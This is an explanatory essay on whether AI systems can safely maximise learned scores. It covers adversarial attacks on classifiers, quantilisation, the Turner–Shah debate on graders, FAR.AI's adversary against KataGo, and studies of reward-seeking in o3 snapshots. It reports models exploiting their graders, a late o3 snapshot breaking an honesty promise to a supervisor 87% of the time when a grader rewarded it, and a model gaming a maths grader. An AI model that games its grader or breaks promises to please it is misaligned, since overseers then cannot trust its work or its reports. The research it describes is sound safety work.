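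Against the trained classifier, an average attack worked 5% of the time, but an attacker who could try 34 attacks on each text and keep the best succeeded on 58% of the texts. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, the figure would have been 83%, so the successes were concentrated on the more vulnerable texts.

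## Can a learned standard of good be maximised safely?

Redwood paid its contractors to look for the classifier's mistakes. An AI system that chooses plans by their score could end up doing the same thing without being told to. Suppose developers train a network to rate how good an outcome would be for people, then build an AI that carries out whichever plan the network rates highest. If the network has errors like those of the classifiers and reward models described so far, a hard enough search will find plans that the network badly overrates. AI safety researchers have disagreed about this for about two decades, often using pictures of faces and cats as their test case.

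### Learning what a face looks like

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed an early design of this kind. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then make that learned standard the goal of more powerful machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a superintelligent machine with such a goal might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that by the time anyone could build such a machine, recognisers would be more accurate than people and wouldn't mistake smiley faces for human happiness. But accuracy on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a recogniser will be hard to fool, since even Nguyen and colleagues' very accurate digit classifier was easy to fool.

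In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one component could ruin the result. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. In it, she replied to Yudkowsky that faces are fragile in the same sense. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but networks that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. She looked at portraits on This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces, and found almost nothing blatantly wrong with them, although she had once seen a face made of neon green goo.

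Adults writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as children drawing a face from memory can forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down this way was closer to the plan in 2009. Learning them from examples produces smaller errors. She calls the distance between the intended goals and the learned ones $d$, and argues that it doesn't have to be zero, since people's values also differ from one another's. More training data should shrink $d$. Her main exception is an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

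### The most facelike image

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied that he would be impressed when the image a network rates as most facelike looks human. A commenter in a related discussion had proposed the same test with cats. If the image a classifier rates as most catlike looks like a cat, then by analogy the best possible world by a learned standard should be pretty good too. Adversarial examples may be so rare that only a deliberate attack finds them, in which case an AI that optimises its own imperfect idea of good might be safe.

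The searches that produced fooling images suggest that the image a classifier scores highest as a cat usually doesn't look like a cat. In those searches, a program kept whichever images scored higher, with no adversary involved.

Grace's defenders objected that nobody makes pictures of faces this way. A face generator turns random numbers into a typical face without maximising anything. One defender set all the random inputs of the well-known generator StyleGAN2-ADA to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. Another commenter pointed out that the most probable inputs don't necessarily give the most probable image, but expected the argument to hold anyway.

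The critics answered that probability is the wrong measure. The most probable essay would be a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated, which is useless to someone who wants an excellent essay. They compared a face generator to a program that produces typical futures. An AI that chooses between futures also needs a scorer, and the scorer has to be right about any strange candidates the search finds.

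The two sides are largely answering different questions. Grace asks whether a network can learn a complicated concept from examples without missing anything essential, and face generators are good evidence that it can. Soares asks whether the learned score still matches the concept where the score is highest, and image classifiers are good evidence that it often doesn't. The defenders ask whether an AI has to go anywhere near that maximum, which depends on how developers build it. Some participants thought the real problem was that an advanced AI will understand human values but may not act on them. Image generators and classifiers provide little evidence about that problem.

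In the same exchange, one critic noted that people recognise faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognising good worlds. Some outcomes that look wonderful to the people labelling them may be awful, and a network that copied human judgment exactly would copy these mistakes. If an AI were given a hard task, building a convincing fake might be easier than doing the task, and the labellers would reward the fake.

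Another commenter suspected that an image optimised to excite one person's face-detecting brain circuits would look as bizarre as the image a classifier scores highest. If so, Soares's test may be too strict, since people recognise faces and choose friends without seeking the stimulus that most excites those circuits.

### Sampling from the top fraction

One of Grace's defenders suggested that an AI could plan the way some image generators draw. These generators combine a model of realistic images with a scorer that steers the picture towards a caption. The scorer alone would produce nightmarish images, but the model keeps the result recognisable. A planner could likewise combine a model of plausible futures with a scorer for good ones.

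A critic replied that this works like the KL penalty on a language model and also gives up quality to stay typical. That is fine for faces, which are common in photographs. The critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce strange faces, or none, however strongly a scorer steered it towards them. Nobody in the exchange ran this experiment. If the prediction is right, a planner that stays close to familiar plans will struggle to do anything very new, even when it would be good.

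Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, formalised this compromise in 2016 with a method called quantilisation. It starts from a base distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a careful person might propose. The program ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each plan by its probability in the base distribution. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches ordinary maximisation.

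If the base distribution gives plan $x$ a probability of $\gamma(x)$, the quantiliser's probability $Q(x)$ is either zero or at most $\gamma(x)/q$. For any measure of harm $h(x)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_x Q(x)\,h(x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x \gamma(x)\,h(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[h].$$

Suppose one base plan in 1,000 leads to disaster, so the expected harm is 0.001. Sampling from the top 1% of plans by score ($q = 0.01$) can raise the expected harm to at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, or one disaster in ten plans. That happens only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1%. If score and harm are unrelated, the risk stays at one in 1,000.

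The quirk in the imaginary cat classifier is a worst case of this kind. It affects one image in 1,000 and always produces the maximum score, so affected images make up a tenth of the top 1%. A quantiliser would pick an affected image 10% of the time, whereas keeping the best of 5,000 images would pick one over 99% of the time. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no plan more than $n$ times as likely as in a single sample. Best-of-100 can therefore also raise expected harm by a factor of at most 100.

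The bound holds even if no one knows which plans are harmful or where the scorer makes mistakes. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing from the base distribution gets a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee against every possible kind of harm.

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution has low expected harm. If base plans had an expected harm of 0.02, the bound for $q = 0.01$ would be 2, which is no constraint on a probability because a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the risk of disaster below one in a million, the base rate would have to be below one in 100 million, and confirming this by random sampling would take about 300 million plans without a failure. The program also has to sample from the distribution people trust, and a model that imitates careful people may differ from them in the rare cases that matter.

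The bound also covers only a single choice. Over ten separate choices, the expected harm in the example could add up to 1. If a disaster takes two unlikely steps in a row and the program quantilises each step separately, the disaster could become 10,000 times as likely.

The main drawback of quantilisation is lower performance, because the same limit applies to brilliant plans. The quantiliser has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a plan that the base distribution would produce once in a million tries, however high the plan's score, and it can never choose a plan that the base distribution would never produce.

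### An AI that cares about its grade

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that developers shouldn't build an AI to maximise a learned score. He described a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them, for example by how many diamonds they would produce. If training succeeds in making the actor care only about high ratings, the actor will look for the grader's errors, because any plan that the grader overrates is a success for the actor.

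Turner compared two ways a mother could change a son who misbehaves at school. She could make him care about whether she judges that he works hard, or make him care about working hard. Only the first boy gains by fooling her. In Turner's example, the second boy's friends are talking about a video game before class. He expects this to make him daydream in maths, so he finds an excuse to walk away. He considers a few options and never searches all possible plans for the one he would rate highest.

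That search is dangerous because there are so many possible plans. With ten options at each of 20 steps there are $10^{20}$ plans, so a grader that badly overrates one in a billion still overrates 100 billion of them. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. He therefore advised against adding more graders or making the grader cleverer. He thought developers should instead train an AI to care about diamonds, and drop any scheme that makes it care about how its plans are rated, even by an imaginary, idealised judge.

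Turner made exceptions for cases where a search has little to exploit, such as a very short list of possible actions. His argument also doesn't cover using a grader during training. Reward changes how a model thinks, but in his view the model doesn't necessarily end up pursuing reward as a goal.

### Would direct values be safer?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, accepted that an AI might fool its grader but questioned whether the alternative avoids the problem. The mother of Turner's second boy could teach him slightly wrong values. He might come to value difficult work for its own sake, and take harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, developers training an AI to value diamonds might mistakenly reward it for making pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. If the AI were powerful, it could then fill the universe with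 pictures or clear quartz.

Turner replied that values don't need to be perfect. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, superintelligent versions of both would still make diamonds. Errors matter much more in an AI that maximises a grader's output, because it searches for the plan the grader rates highest, and one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result.

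Shah answered that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the AI can't find and exploit its errors. He also doubted that an AI with direct values would avoid this kind of search. An AI that values diamonds might find a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities. It would then have to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond, and its drive for efficiency would push it towards whatever it wrongly counts as a diamond. Turner responded that such an AI may stumble on errors but wants to avoid them, while a grade-maximiser seeks them out. Shah wasn't persuaded by this distinction, because an AI with mistaken values has no other standard by which to recognise the mistake.

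Turner makes a good case that wanting a high grade adds a motive to find errors, and Shah makes an equally good one that the remaining errors could still be large without that motive. Which design is safer depends on how large each one's errors would be in practice, and neither Turner nor Shah had measurements.

Other commenters worried that an AI that searches less will lose to competitors that search more. Turner thought the opposite, because an AI that considers every possible plan wastes effort guarding against its own worst ideas. One commenter pointed out that people search only a little and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. Turner replied that most such cases involve other people optimising ideas to win converts, but conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

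The dispute also affects what researchers should work on. Shah thought better ways of judging an AI's behaviour would be useful even to developers trying to give it direct values, because they need some way to notice that it has learned the wrong ones. Turner thought researchers who keep thinking in terms of graders will waste time trying to make the graders impossible to exploit.

### When a model exploits its helper

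Many proposals for making an AI safe use a second model, the helper, to train or check the main model. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI argues that the danger depends on whether the main model can exploit the helper and whether anything pushes it to do so. FAR.AI describes its ratings, shown in the table, as subjective.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
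|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplifying an imitator with copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a model after training | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to exploit the helper's errors is highest when its score drives training. The training process itself searches for those errors, so this can be a problem even if the main system doesn't want anything. The small model that learned to answer every maths problem with one empty sentence probably had no concept of a grader. Turner's remedy concerns what a finished AI cares about, so it doesn't address exploitation that arises through training.

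Imitation carries less risk because the model is trained only to match its examples, but its performance levels off at roughly human level. Amplification is meant to exceed that level by having the imitator send questions to copies of itself. The imitator has an incentive to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, but it also has a lot of information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer can cause errors in the rest.

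An audit doesn't train the model, so auditing looks fairly safe, but each retry after a failed audit selects a little for models that pass. A company that has spent a lot of money on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failure. It will adjust the training and try again.

FAR.AI's best evidence that capable helpers will still be vulnerable comes from Go. Its researchers used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person, to train an opponent against it. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move. These results also count against Hibbard's assumption that a recogniser better than people would be hard to fool, although Go is a narrow skill and a more general system might be harder to fool.

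*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a 20% chance that researchers solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. These are guesses, but they explain why FAR.AI prefers methods that would still work with vulnerable helpers. An overseer that keeps learning during training is a partial safeguard, since people can correct it when the main system starts to exploit it. To do so, they have to notice the exploits and correct the overseer faster than the main system finds new ones.

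### Do trained models aim at the grader?

Turner told Shah he expected that developers would not, even by accident, end up with AIs that maximise a grader's output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

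Asking the model doesn't work well either. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers from a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader favours double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favours single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. If $R$ is the share of solutions with double quotes, the measure is

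$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: double, leaders: single}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: single, leaders: double}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the leadership.

The method uses two authorities because a first attempt with one failed. When the documents covered only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership would adopt a coding style required by EU law, inferring that the leadership must want it too. Setting two authorities against each other removes this ambiguity. To test this, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

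They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and leadership, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. When the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, a late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were swapped, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early snapshot to 4.2 in the late one.

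The early snapshot broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but the difference between the two copies is more reliable because both read about honesty.

Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader during training. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was affecting what it did.

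These results count against Turner's expectation, since nobody set out to make o3 take its grader into account. But they support only part of his worry, because a model that adjusts its code to suit a grader is very different from one that searches every possible plan for the highest grade. The o3 snapshots also had no safety training, and the tests covered little besides coding.

One explanation for the trend is that working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, while a task-specific trick helps on only one, so varied training would reinforce the general habit more often. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning becomes dominant by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly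 constant factor.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues want to replace such arguments with measurements. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, appears in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) and describes numerically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It could help developers find out why a model like o3 came to favour its grader and change that part of the training, but it doesn't estimate how many models favour their graders.

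The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model without making it aim to satisfy the grader. Comparing the two training runs might show why the results differed.
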